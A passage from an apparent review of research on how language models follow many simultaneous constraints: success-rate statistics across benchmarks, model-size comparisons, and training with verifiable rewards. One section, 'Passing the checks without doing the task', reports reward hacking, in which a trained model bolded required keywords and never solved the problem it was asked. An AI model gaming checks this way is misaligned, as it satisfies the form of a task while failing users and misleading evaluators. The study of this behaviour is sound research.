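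Harada and colleagues calculated the predictions more carefully for six models by multiplying each constraint's own success rate. At ten constraints, the predictions missed by 34 points on average when the rates came from prompts with one constraint, and by 2 points when they came from prompts with all ten. Half of the models succeeded on 4% of requests or fewer, which makes a small error easier to achieve. The more accurate method also needs results from prompts with ten constraints, so it can't forecast performance from shorter lists. When the researchers fitted a curve to results from requests with up to five constraints and extended it to ten, it missed by 15 points on average.

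Models can follow a constraint much less often when others are added. In the group's programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code within 79 characters 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Another coding benchmark, *SWE-IF* (2025), attributes a similar collapse to the success rates for individual instructions multiplying together. Even the best models it tested meet a single instruction less than 90% of the time, and most of the advanced models succeed on fewer than half of the tasks with three or more instructions.

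### Up to twelve constraints

Vasileva's study extends the range to twelve constraints. It draws on 36 types of constraint in eight groups, from forbidden words and bullet lists to exact character counts, alphabetical sentence order and logic puzzles. Each request gives a topic and lists its constraints in random order. One example asks for a short essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The request is possible because none of the three required words contains an "e", but the essay can't use "renewable", "energy" or "the".

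Vasileva ran 15 models on 4,527 requests at temperature 0 and used only programs to check the results. A program discarded combinations of constraints it found contradictory, which were about 32% of combinations at four constraints and 98% at twelve. Numeric settings came from the same ranges regardless of the number of constraints, so that longer lists wouldn't contain harder versions of them.

The average per-constraint rate fell gradually:

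per-constraint rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint left the rate at about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this formula to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. The rate of meeting all constraints fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

Vasileva concludes that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but this holds only for the two strongest models. The rate of satisfying all constraints first fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5 and at six for Claude 4.7 Opus. For twelve of the 15 models, it fell below 50% at three or fewer. These thresholds depend on the choice of constraints, many of which are harder than those a typical user sets. Averaged over all models and list lengths, responses had the exact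 word count or exact character count no more than 15% of the time.

The limit on output length also caused some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's steep decline in the main test. With a higher limit, the model kept 88% of its per-constraint rate with each added constraint, instead of 73%.

### Which constraints fail first

Each added constraint reduced success on structural constraints, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, by about twice as large a share of the starting rate as it did for constraints on particular words and letters. Success also fell quickly on rules about the order or length of successive sentences. It held up best on constraints that forbade a word. Models met these 90% of the time overall, and with eight or more constraints their success rate was still 89% of its starting value.

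Vasileva argues that the fragile constraints are those a model has to track throughout the response. As evidence, the study compares strict pass rates with partial credit. A response with 48 words instead of 50 gets 96% partial credit but still fails. For the rule that no word may appear twice, average partial credit was 79% and the pass rate was 28%. Success tended to decline faster on constraints with a wider gap between the two scores (a correlation of −0.58). The gap also depends on how each checker awards partial credit, so it imperfectly measures whether a model understood the rule.

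The forbidden-letter constraint doesn't fit this explanation well. It requires attention to every word, yet its pass rate stayed near 50% regardless of the number of other constraints. When models tried to comply but failed, 71% of the first violations came in the first fifth of the response.

Vasileva also included 444 requests that are impossible to satisfy, to see which constraint a model drops. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, models included the word at least 73% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. No model passed every check on any impossible request, which is some evidence that the checkers work. However, the checkers have loopholes, and 82% of the responses that passed the code-block constraint contained empty blocks.

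### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model for a plan before its response made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same output limit. Asking the model to check and revise its response raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

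Retries helped more. The program accepted a request if any of five responses met every constraint. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If five attempts were independent, a request with a 30% chance of success on each would succeed at least once 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points. The five responses almost always differed in wording, but the model tended to fail the same requests again. Correction and retries let models handle only one or two more constraints before success fell below 50%.

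### Are the failures independent?

The product rule assumes independence. Without it, as explained earlier, the all-constraints rate depends on whether the misses fall in the same responses. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) gives the limits for a model that has to recall several facts from a prompt, and the same mathematics applies to constraints. If each has the same rate p:

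1 − k(1 − p) ≤ P(all constraints met) ≤ p

If a model satisfies each of ten constraints 95% of the time, it could satisfy all ten at once anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the failures are independent, the rate is about 60%.

There are reasons to expect the constraints to be nearly independent. Harada and colleagues note in their Japanese paper that they had removed contradictory constraints, and that few constraints matter at any one moment. For example, a license notice matters only at the top of a program, and a rule about variable names only where the code introduces a variable.

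Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation between results was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both always pass or fail together. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter.

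A simple check seems to contradict this. In requests with eight constraints, models met each constraint about 41% of the time on average. If these rates simply multiplied, models would meet all eight in 0.08% of requests (0.41^8). They did so in 5.7%, about 70 times as often.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5's rate was 80.2%, which gives 17% when raised to the eighth power, while Kimi K2.6's was 14.7%, which gives practically zero. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that.

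Differences between constraints can also raise the joint success rate, but only if easy constraints tend to appear together. Suppose half the requests contain only constraints with a 70% success rate, and the other half only constraints with a 12% rate. The average is still 41%, but the joint rate for eight constraints is 2.9%. Drawing constraints at random wouldn't produce this effect, because most requests would mix easy and hard ones. Vasileva's draws weren't entirely random, since the compatibility program rejected about 82% of combinations at eight constraints.

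The rest probably comes from failures that occur together. Even weak correlations add up across the 28 pairs in a set of eight constraints. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, lets the success rate vary from request to request. Under it, a language model that meets each constraint 41% of the time would meet all eight about 0.5% of the time if every pair had a correlation of 0.067. That is six times the product rule's figure.

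Missing answer tags, described earlier, can have a much larger effect. If half of a model's responses lack the tags and fail every check, while the other half meet each constraint 82% of the time, the average is again 41%, but the model meets all eight constraints in 10% of its responses. Vasileva's correlations may understate such effects because each is a median across models, which can hide a strong correlation found in only a few of them.

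Vasileva's own comparison also shows a higher success rate than independence predicts, by about 4 percentage points at eight constraints and 1 point at twelve. The study treats the result at twelve as approximate independence, but the actual rate of 1.4% was more than three times the predicted rate.

*ComplexIF* (2026) found a similar pattern. The 14 models it tested solved an average of 33.5% of tasks with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. The product rule would predict 11% with two and 4% with three. The paper attributes the difference to some tasks making all their constraints hard to meet, so failures cluster in those tasks.

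Constraints can also interfere with each other, which lowers joint success. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions and found 15 that were logically impossible. It reports that about 12% of the others failed far more often than their separate rates predict, though its confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% doesn't include that estimate. In one response to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini output JSON, which broke four of the other instructions. Vasileva's average correlation doesn't rule out that a minority of pairs interfere this way.

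The product rule explains why success collapses, but it gives good estimates only when the per-constraint success rates come from the same model, the same kinds of constraint and lists of the same length. Rates averaged over many models can be badly misleading.

### Two sizes of Llama

None of Vasileva's 15 models is known to be small, so the study can't show whether small models lose more with each added constraint. Its clearest size comparison is between two Llama 3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter model met 44.6% of individual constraints and met every constraint in 11.6% of requests, compared with 46.4% and 12.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Their per-constraint rates also fell at almost the same pace as constraints were added. Vasileva concludes that scale doesn't predict performance on this test, but the other evidence comes largely from closed models of undisclosed size,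 and missing answer tags lowered some of their scores. Both Llama models also have far more than ten billion parameters, so size could still matter more among smaller models.

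## Do small models lose more with each added constraint?

Small models start from a lower success rate than large ones. Whether they also lose more with each added constraint depends on how the loss is measured and how many constraints there are. With up to three constraints, small and large models in one family keep about the same share of their starting rate. With dozens of constraints, weaker models usually keep a smaller share, but most of those comparisons involve models of undisclosed size.

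Researchers have measured this decline since at least 2023, when Jiang and colleagues released the FollowBench benchmark. It starts with a plain instruction and adds one constraint per level, up to five, and a strong language model checks the responses. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), almost all of the 13 models in that study did worse at level five than at level one.

### Points lost and share kept

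Suppose adding constraints lowers one model's success rate from 90% to 45% and another's from 40% to 20%. The first model loses 45 percentage points and the second loses 20, but both keep half of their starting rate. We can use the loss in points to measure how many more requests fail, and the share kept to check whether the constraints hurt one model more than its starting rate would lead us to expect.

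### Up to three constraints in a conversation

*ComplexIF* tests requests that build up over a conversation. It takes requests from existing benchmarks, removes their formatting requirements, and has a language model play a user who develops the task over 4 to 10 turns. It then adds one to three constraints from IFBench, placing them in different turns. Only the final response is scored, and it must satisfy every constraint from the conversation.

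In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two turns later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

To make sure the tasks were possible, the researchers had GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each one up to eight times. They kept the 1,245 tasks for which at least one attempt met every constraint. The table shows the all-constraints rate by number of constraints. The Qwen and Gemma models ran with thinking off, and the Claude and Gemini models with it on.

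| Model | One | Two | Three | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 11.6% | 8.4% | 13.6 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.2% | 17.5% | 11.2% | 19.0 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% | 21.3 | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 26.5 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 25.4 | 38% |
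| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 27.7 | 53% |

The larger Qwen and Gemma models lose more points than the smaller ones, but most models keep about a third of their starting rate, however strong they are. The two Gemini models in the study are the main exceptions and keep about half. Across all tasks, Qwen3.5 improves only from 14.8% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 27 billion.

The shares are rough estimates because only 215 tasks have three constraints. Qwen3.5-4B solved 15 of them and the 27B model solved 24. The 4B model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

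*ComplexIF* also reports that the per-constraint rate stays flat, averaging 33% to 40%, as constraints are added, and concludes that extra constraints don't make each one harder to satisfy. But for Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rises from 19.7% in tasks with one constraint to 29.1% in tasks with three, while for the 27B model it rises only from 30.2% to 33.5%. An extra constraint is unlikely to make the others easier, so tasks with more constraints probably contain easier ones. The filter could cause this, because it keeps a three-constraint task only if a strong model meets all three constraints in a single response, which removes many combinations that include a very hard constraint.

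This weakens the finding that small and large models keep the same share of their starting rate. If the constraints in the longer tasks had been as hard as those in the shorter ones, the 4B model would probably have kept less of its starting rate. Harada and colleagues, who kept the tasks the same, did find that per-constraint rates fell as they added constraints.

Lengthening the conversation from 4 to 10 turns made no measurable difference, and models met constraints given in the first turn as often as those given just before the final response. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures, at least in conversations of this length.

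### Longer lists of ordinary requirements

A second set of 1,471 tasks in *ComplexIF* has requirements that a program can't easily check, such as staying in character as a tour guide. Three language models judged most of these requirements, and the table gives the average of their all-constraints rates.

| Model | 1–3 items | 4–6 items | 7–9 items | 10–14 items | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
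| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 30.8% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.8% | 63.4% | 55.2% | 35.3% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.6% | 70.5% | 64.5% | 42.4% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.3% | 69.2% | 60.1% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.0% | 73.2% | 66.2% | 38.3% | 49% |

Here the small Qwen models lose more than the 27B model, both in points and proportionally. The gap between the 4B and 27B models grows from 5 points on the shortest lists to 12 on the longest in the table. The pattern is the opposite for Gemma, whose larger model leads by 4 to 6 points on lists of up to nine items but trails by 3 on longer ones. With 236 tasks in that last group, the 3-point difference could be due to chance, and the 12B Gemma model is slightly above the cutoff for a small model.

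The Qwen results on these tasks are the best direct evidence that small models lose more as requirements accumulate. They don't settle the question, because tasks with many requirements differ from tasks with few in other ways, such as how much the user asks for. The judges also agreed only moderately on individual requirements after correcting for chance, although they ranked the models almost identically.

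### What thinking adds

Thinking made a bigger difference than model size. In a separate run on the tasks that programs check, *ComplexIF* compared two Qwen3.5 models with thinking off and on, using Qwen's recommended settings.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |

With thinking on, the 9B model beats the 27B model with thinking off by almost six points and is about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 26.2% with thinking on. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose reasoning can't be turned off, scored 12.7% at low effort and 23.1% at high effort.

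With thinking, the 27B Qwen model's lead over the smaller one grew from 6.3 points to 9.6, though the ratio of their rates hardly changed, going from about 1.4 to 1.3. These figures average over tasks with one, two and three constraints, so they don't show whether thinking slows the decline as constraints are added or only raises the starting rate.

Thinking lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. As a result, the 9B model with thinking needs about two and a half to three times as much total computation as the 27B model without it, even though it does less per token. But it needs only a third of the memory, which may matter more on a laptop.

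The settings matter too. When the 9B model ran with thinking on and always picked the most likely next token, it fell into repetition loops and used up its output limit on 73% of the tasks. With the recommended settings, this happened on 2%.

Whether thinking is on probably also explains much of the difference between published scores for the same small model. *ComplexIF* reports that Qwen3.5-4B, with thinking off, meets all constraints on 28.3% of IFBench prompts under strict checking. Qwen reports 59.2%, apparently with thinking on.

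### Constraints elsewhere in a document

*LIFT* instead tests whether a model follows the constraints on one section of a document less well when other sections also have constraints. In its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, the model writes a document from a topic and an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, in a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times.

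Programs check some constraints, and a language model judges others, such as whether a section covers a required point. A document's score is a weighted average, with 10% for following the outline and 90% for the constraints. A model can therefore score well without ever satisfying every constraint at once.

The researchers label the four versions of each outline few, some, many and numerous, according to how many constraints they contain. To isolate the effect of distant constraints, they compared sections that had the same number of constraints of their own across the four versions. They fitted a straight line to the section scores, and its slope is the average change in score from one version to the next.

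The table shows the slopes in points on a scale from 0 to 100, the document scores for short outlines, and the average score on "flat" requests, which have no outline.

| Model | Total parameters | Change per step | Few constraints | Numerous | Flat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | undisclosed | −5.5 | 71 | 47 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | −4.7 | 75 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 20 billion | −3.8 | 84 | 71 | 67 |
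| Claude Haiku 4.5 | undisclosed | −3.5 | 71 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | undisclosed | −2.7 | 68 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | −1.5 | 97 | 93 | 71 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | −1.1 | 89 | 81 | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | −0.7 | 95 | 92 | 81 |

*LIFT* concludes that distant constraints barely affect frontier models but steadily weaken smaller ones. The open models, whose sizes are known, fit this pattern. The two with 20 and 32 billion parameters lose about four to five points per step, while the two with more than a trillion lose about one. The trillion-parameter models are also newer, so size isn't the only possible reason.

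None of the open models with a slope is small by the definition used here. Qwen3-32B, a large model, loses almost as much per step as GPT-5 nano. The result therefore separates the strongest current models from the rest more clearly than small models from large ones. The small model Qwen2.5-7B averages 42 over the whole benchmark, well below Qwen3-32B, but an average score does not measure how fast a model declines.

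Generation also matters within a product line. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 nano have about the same average score on documents with an outline, but GPT-5.4 nano loses only half as many points per step to distant constraints.

The strongest models also benefit from starting close to 100. On long outlines, GPT-5.5 fell from 98 to 91 and GPT-5 nano fell from 67 to 47. GPT-5 nano lost far more points, but its shortfall from 100 grew by a factor of only 1.6, from 33 points to 53, while GPT-5.5's grew by a factor of more than 4, from 2 points to 9.

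### Why GPT-5 nano ties with GPT-5.5 on flat requests

On flat requests, every constraint applies to the whole response, as in IFEval. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.5 both average 71 on these, which is consistent with the large difference in their slopes because models with the same average can decline at different rates. GPT-5 nano scores 73 on flat requests with up to six constraints and 68 on those with up to ten, while GPT-5.5 scores 71 and 72. These small changes fit the pattern on outlined documents, but they are within the margin of error.

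GPT-5.5 averages 96 on outlined documents but 71 on flat requests, which have far fewer constraints. The number of constraints can't explain this drop, since almost every model that *LIFT* compared still scored lower on flat requests when both kinds had ten constraints or fewer.

Contradictory constraints may explain part of GPT-5.5's drop. The program that generates the tasks doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict, and a flat request applies all of them to one text. For example, a response that has to be entirely in capital letters can't easily include working code. Impossible combinations would limit every model's score and hide real differences between models. However, the open model Kimi K3 averages 84 on flat requests, so contradictions can't account for all of GPT-5.5's drop.

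The judge adds some uncertainty to both kinds of score. In a sample, it accepted 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators rejected. If weaker models produce more of the responses that the judge wrongly accepts, the true gap between weak and strong models is wider than the scores show.

### Ten to five hundred keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested many more constraints, all of one simple kind. They asked 20 models for a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 specific words, such as "accountability". A program counted the required words, and each score is a per-constraint rate averaged over five runs.

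Performance declined in three ways. The best reasoning models were almost perfect up to a threshold of 150 words or more and then fell. GPT-4.1 and some others declined at a fairly steady pace. The weakest models dropped steeply at first and then leveled off at 7% to 15%. The decline also differed among the three GPT-4.1 models, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes.

| Words required | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
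|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 93.2% | 72.8% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 80.0% | 51.6% |
| 250 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 25.7% |
| 500 | 48.9% | 27.2% | 16.2% |

With ten words, the three models score almost equally. By 100 words, nano has lost 42 points and GPT-4.1 only 3. Between 100 and 500 words, GPT-4.1 mini loses the most, and GPT-4.1 loses more than nano, 47 points against 35, because nano has fewer points left to lose. A study that stopped at 100 words would therefore find a large decline only in the cheaper models.

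The models with the steepest percentage declines still followed roughly the same number of instructions as the list grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku's percentages work out to about 39 of 50 required words, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500. Because the count stayed near 40, its percentage fell by about half whenever the list doubled. Llama 4 Scout did much the same, with between 23 and 34 words at every length from 50 upward.

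Report length may set this limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku took between 9 and 12 seconds at every list length, which suggests that its reports hardly grew, while GPT-4.1's time rose from 12 seconds to 31. A model that always writes a page can fit in only so many required words, and that limit wouldn't show how many constraints it could track in a task that needs no extra length.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally did better, with exceptions. For example, when asked to include 100 words, GPT-4o included 49.0%, slightly fewer than GPT-4.1 nano. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, whose sizes are known, both use 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick 400 billion. At 100 words, Scout included 27% and Maverick 50%. Maverick's figure is only a rough estimate because its five runs had a standard deviation of 27 points.

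Frontier models can now follow far more instructions at once. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test and found that current models included all 500 words. When the test used a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Arize tested no small models, so it isn't clear whether they have improved as quickly.

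### When every rule has to hold

An average of 99% over 5,000 words still leaves about 50 missing from each report. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules and found that the all-constraints rate reaches zero much sooner. Every request was for a short essay and included the same five rules, among them a word-count range, the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows, for each model and list length, the share of 160 responses that met every rule.

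| Rules | Qwen 27B | Qwen 35B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.8% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 35.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 9.4% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The differences between the models have vanished by 80 rules, but the models may still be following most of the rules. By the product rule, a model that met each of 80 rules 95% of the time would meet all of them in only 2% of its responses. The all-constraints rate is therefore useful for comparing models only when the list is short, and the per-constraint rate only when it is long.

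Eliav's two Qwen models are a weak test of size because they have similar parameter counts and both are large. The study doesn't name their generation, and the 35B model may be a mixture-of-experts model, like the Qwen3.5 model of that size in *ComplexIF*. The 35B model leads by 14 points with ten rules and by less than a point with 40.

The study mainly set out to test whether the layout of the rules matters. Markdown had no reliable advantage over plain text for any model, and Qwen 35B did up to five points better with plain text. The position of the rules mattered somewhat more. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-constraint rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Neither effect depended consistently on the models' size or strength, so developers would have to test layout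 and position on the model they use.

### The same counts applied to every study

The next table shows both kinds of loss, calculated for a weaker and a stronger model in each study. Each row gives the weaker model's figure first.

| Study and range | Models | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComplexIF*, 1 to 3 constraints | Qwen3.5-4B, 27B | 13 and 19 | 36% and 37% |
| *ComplexIF*, 1–3 to 10–14 judged items | Qwen3.5-4B, 27B | 38 and 31 | 45% and 58% |
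| *LIFT*, few to numerous, short outlines | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.5 | 24 and 4 | 66% and 96% |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 10 to 100 words | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 | 42 and 3 | 55% and 97% |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 100 to 500 words | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 | 35 and 47 | 31% and 51% |
| Eliav, 10 to 40 rules | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 | 73 and 70 | 14% and 25% |

The weaker model keeps a smaller share of its score in five of the six rows and an almost equal share in the other. Which model loses more points varies from row to row. The first row is also the only one that stops at three constraints, and its longer tasks probably contain easier constraints. *ComplexIF* and *LIFT* therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *ComplexIF* bases its claim that model strength doesn't matter on relative losses over short lists, while *LIFT* measures points lost on lists of up to dozens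 of constraints, with frontier models that start near the maximum score.

However, a weaker model is not necessarily a smaller one. Only the two Qwen3.5 rows compare models of known size, and one of them shows almost no difference. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean a fast decline. In Vasileva's results, GPT-5.5 and the two Llama 3.1 models all kept more than 93% of their per-constraint rate with each added constraint, although GPT-5.5 met all constraints at once about five times as often as the Llama models.

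Results for another pair of Llama models suggest that a small model can match a large one on many individual constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested models on prompts with up to 20 constraints. Llama 3.1 8B avoided forbidden keywords 82% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 81%. The smaller model was slightly better at avoiding unsupported superlatives (73% against 69%) and slightly worse at hitting a readability target (77% against 81%). These rates don't measure how quickly performance fell as constraints were added.

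A cleaner test would use constraints that are equally hard and don't interact. Kutomanov built one by giving a model a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Every replacement is a separate trial with a single correct result. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov tested only this model, whose size is undisclosed. Running the same test on several sizes of one open model family would show whether small models can handle fewer rules.

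A small model's lower starting point matters when choosing a model, even if small and large models decline at the same rate. On *ComplexIF*'s judged tasks with seven to nine requirements, Qwen3.5-4B satisfies all of them about half the time, while the 27B model does so 65% of the time. The 27B model drops below half only when there are ten or more requirements.

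## Can training close the gap in constraint following?

Training can close much of the gap between small and large models on the kinds of constraint they are trained on, but there is little evidence that it does so on unfamiliar ones. A well-trained small model can match a much larger model that hasn't had the same training. But when researchers train both sizes the same way, the gap shrinks on IFEval and stays the same or widens on most less familiar tests. Training can also teach a model to pass the checks while neglecting the task.

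### One training step

The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers each prompt several times, a program scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write sample answers, because the program only checks the responses the model produces.

Suppose a prompt asks for a description of the moon in exactly two sentences that include the word "tide". One training step works like this:

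1. The model writes several responses, with some randomness so that they differ. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16 per prompt, but this example uses four.
2. A program counts the sentences in each response and searches it for "tide".
3. Each response earns one point for every constraint it satisfies.
4. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

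The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

| Response | Two sentences | Includes "tide" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2 | +1.4 |
| B | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1.4 |

Here, the step makes response A more likely and response D less likely. This algorithm is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and most of the experiments below use it or a variant.

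An all-or-nothing reward would give A one point and the others none, so B and C would count as no better than D. If no response in a group satisfied both constraints, all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. This is a bigger problem for weaker models. By the product rule, a model that meets each of five constraints 60% of the time meets all five in only 8% of its responses. About a quarter of its groups of 16 would then contain no response that meets all five.

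The method therefore depends on the model already succeeding some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval and found that the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was over 20% higher than the chance of success in a single attempt. Reinforcement learning can make those occasional successes more common.

### From Tülu 3 to unfamiliar constraints

The method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its Tülu 3 models. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, which were math problems and requests with IFEval's types of constraint. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and none if it failed. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point:

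objective = reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

A lower β lets the model change more to increase its reward. *Tulu 3* found that models that changed more usually had lower average scores across all tests.

On IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 81.1% to 82.4%, and the 70-billion-parameter model from 82.6% to 83.2%. Both gains are small enough to be chance. The researchers also trained the larger model with a lower learning rate, so it barely moved from its starting point.

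Pyatkin and colleagues got much larger gains. They rewarded each constraint separately, put up to five or six constraints in a prompt, and added their 29 new training constraints to IFEval's 25. The table shows scores before and after training for three instruction-tuned models.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
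| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

The IFBench scores are the better evidence of a general skill, because none of IFBench's constraints appeared in training. All three models gained at least 14 points on it but still scored below 50%. Training with several constraints per prompt also worked better than training with one. Prompts with up to five or six constraints gave the best results, even though the tests never have more than three.

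Training base models directly and having them reason before answering gave even higher IFBench scores of 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 53.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the resulting Qwen model did poorly on other benchmarks, solving only 15.3% of the GSM8K math problems and winning 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues did not compare different sizes of one model family, so their results show how much training can improve constraint following but not whether it closes the gap between small and large models.

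### A 2.6-billion-parameter model before and after

Liquid AI made *LFM2-2.6B-Exp*, an experimental version of its LFM2-2.6B model, by further training the original with reinforcement learning alone, on instruction following, knowledge and math. The two models have the same number of parameters. Smith, writing for the website Aigazine, gives the company's published scores.

| Test | LFM2-2.6B | LFM2-2.6B-Exp |
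|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 24.7% | 44.4% |
| IFEval | 81.3% | 88.1% |
| Multi-IF (constraints over several turns) | 60.5% | 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 47.6% | 53.9% |

Since the size didn't change, the gains must come from training. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the original model had gone through fine-tuning, preference training and merging with other versions, but not reinforcement learning. The report lists the original model's IFEval score as 79.6%, almost two points below the figure in the table, so small differences between such scores mean little.

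Liquid AI points out that its new model beats DeepSeek-R1-0528, which is 263 times larger, on IFBench. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 41.5% for the DeepSeek model, which supports the comparison, though this figure averages the all-constraints and per-constraint rates. DeepSeek released R1-0528 before IFBench existed, while Liquid AI trained its model specifically to follow instructions. The result shows that a small model can overtake a large one that lacks such training, but not what the large model would score with it.

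### Passing the checks without doing the task

If the reward depends only on checks of a response's form, the model may learn to satisfy them and ignore the rest of the request, a problem called reward hacking.

In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. The trained Tülu model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which judges general response quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

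They tried to fix this with a reward model, a second model that scores overall quality. A response that satisfied constraints got an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6% but erased most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The IFBench score was only 30%, compared with 44.6% without the fix and 25.5% before training.

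*LIFT* instead makes the task itself part of the constraints. On its training set, LIFT-Train, the model writes documents and earns rewards for covering specified content as well as for meeting formal requirements. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either LIFT-Train or IFTrain, the older data from Pyatkin and colleagues.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
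|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each training set helped most on the tests that resemble it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set and include requirements about content. On AdvancedIF, which uses grading criteria written by experts, the model's score fell 1.8 points after training on IFTrain and rose 0.9 points after training on LIFT-Train. These changes are too small to establish much on their own.

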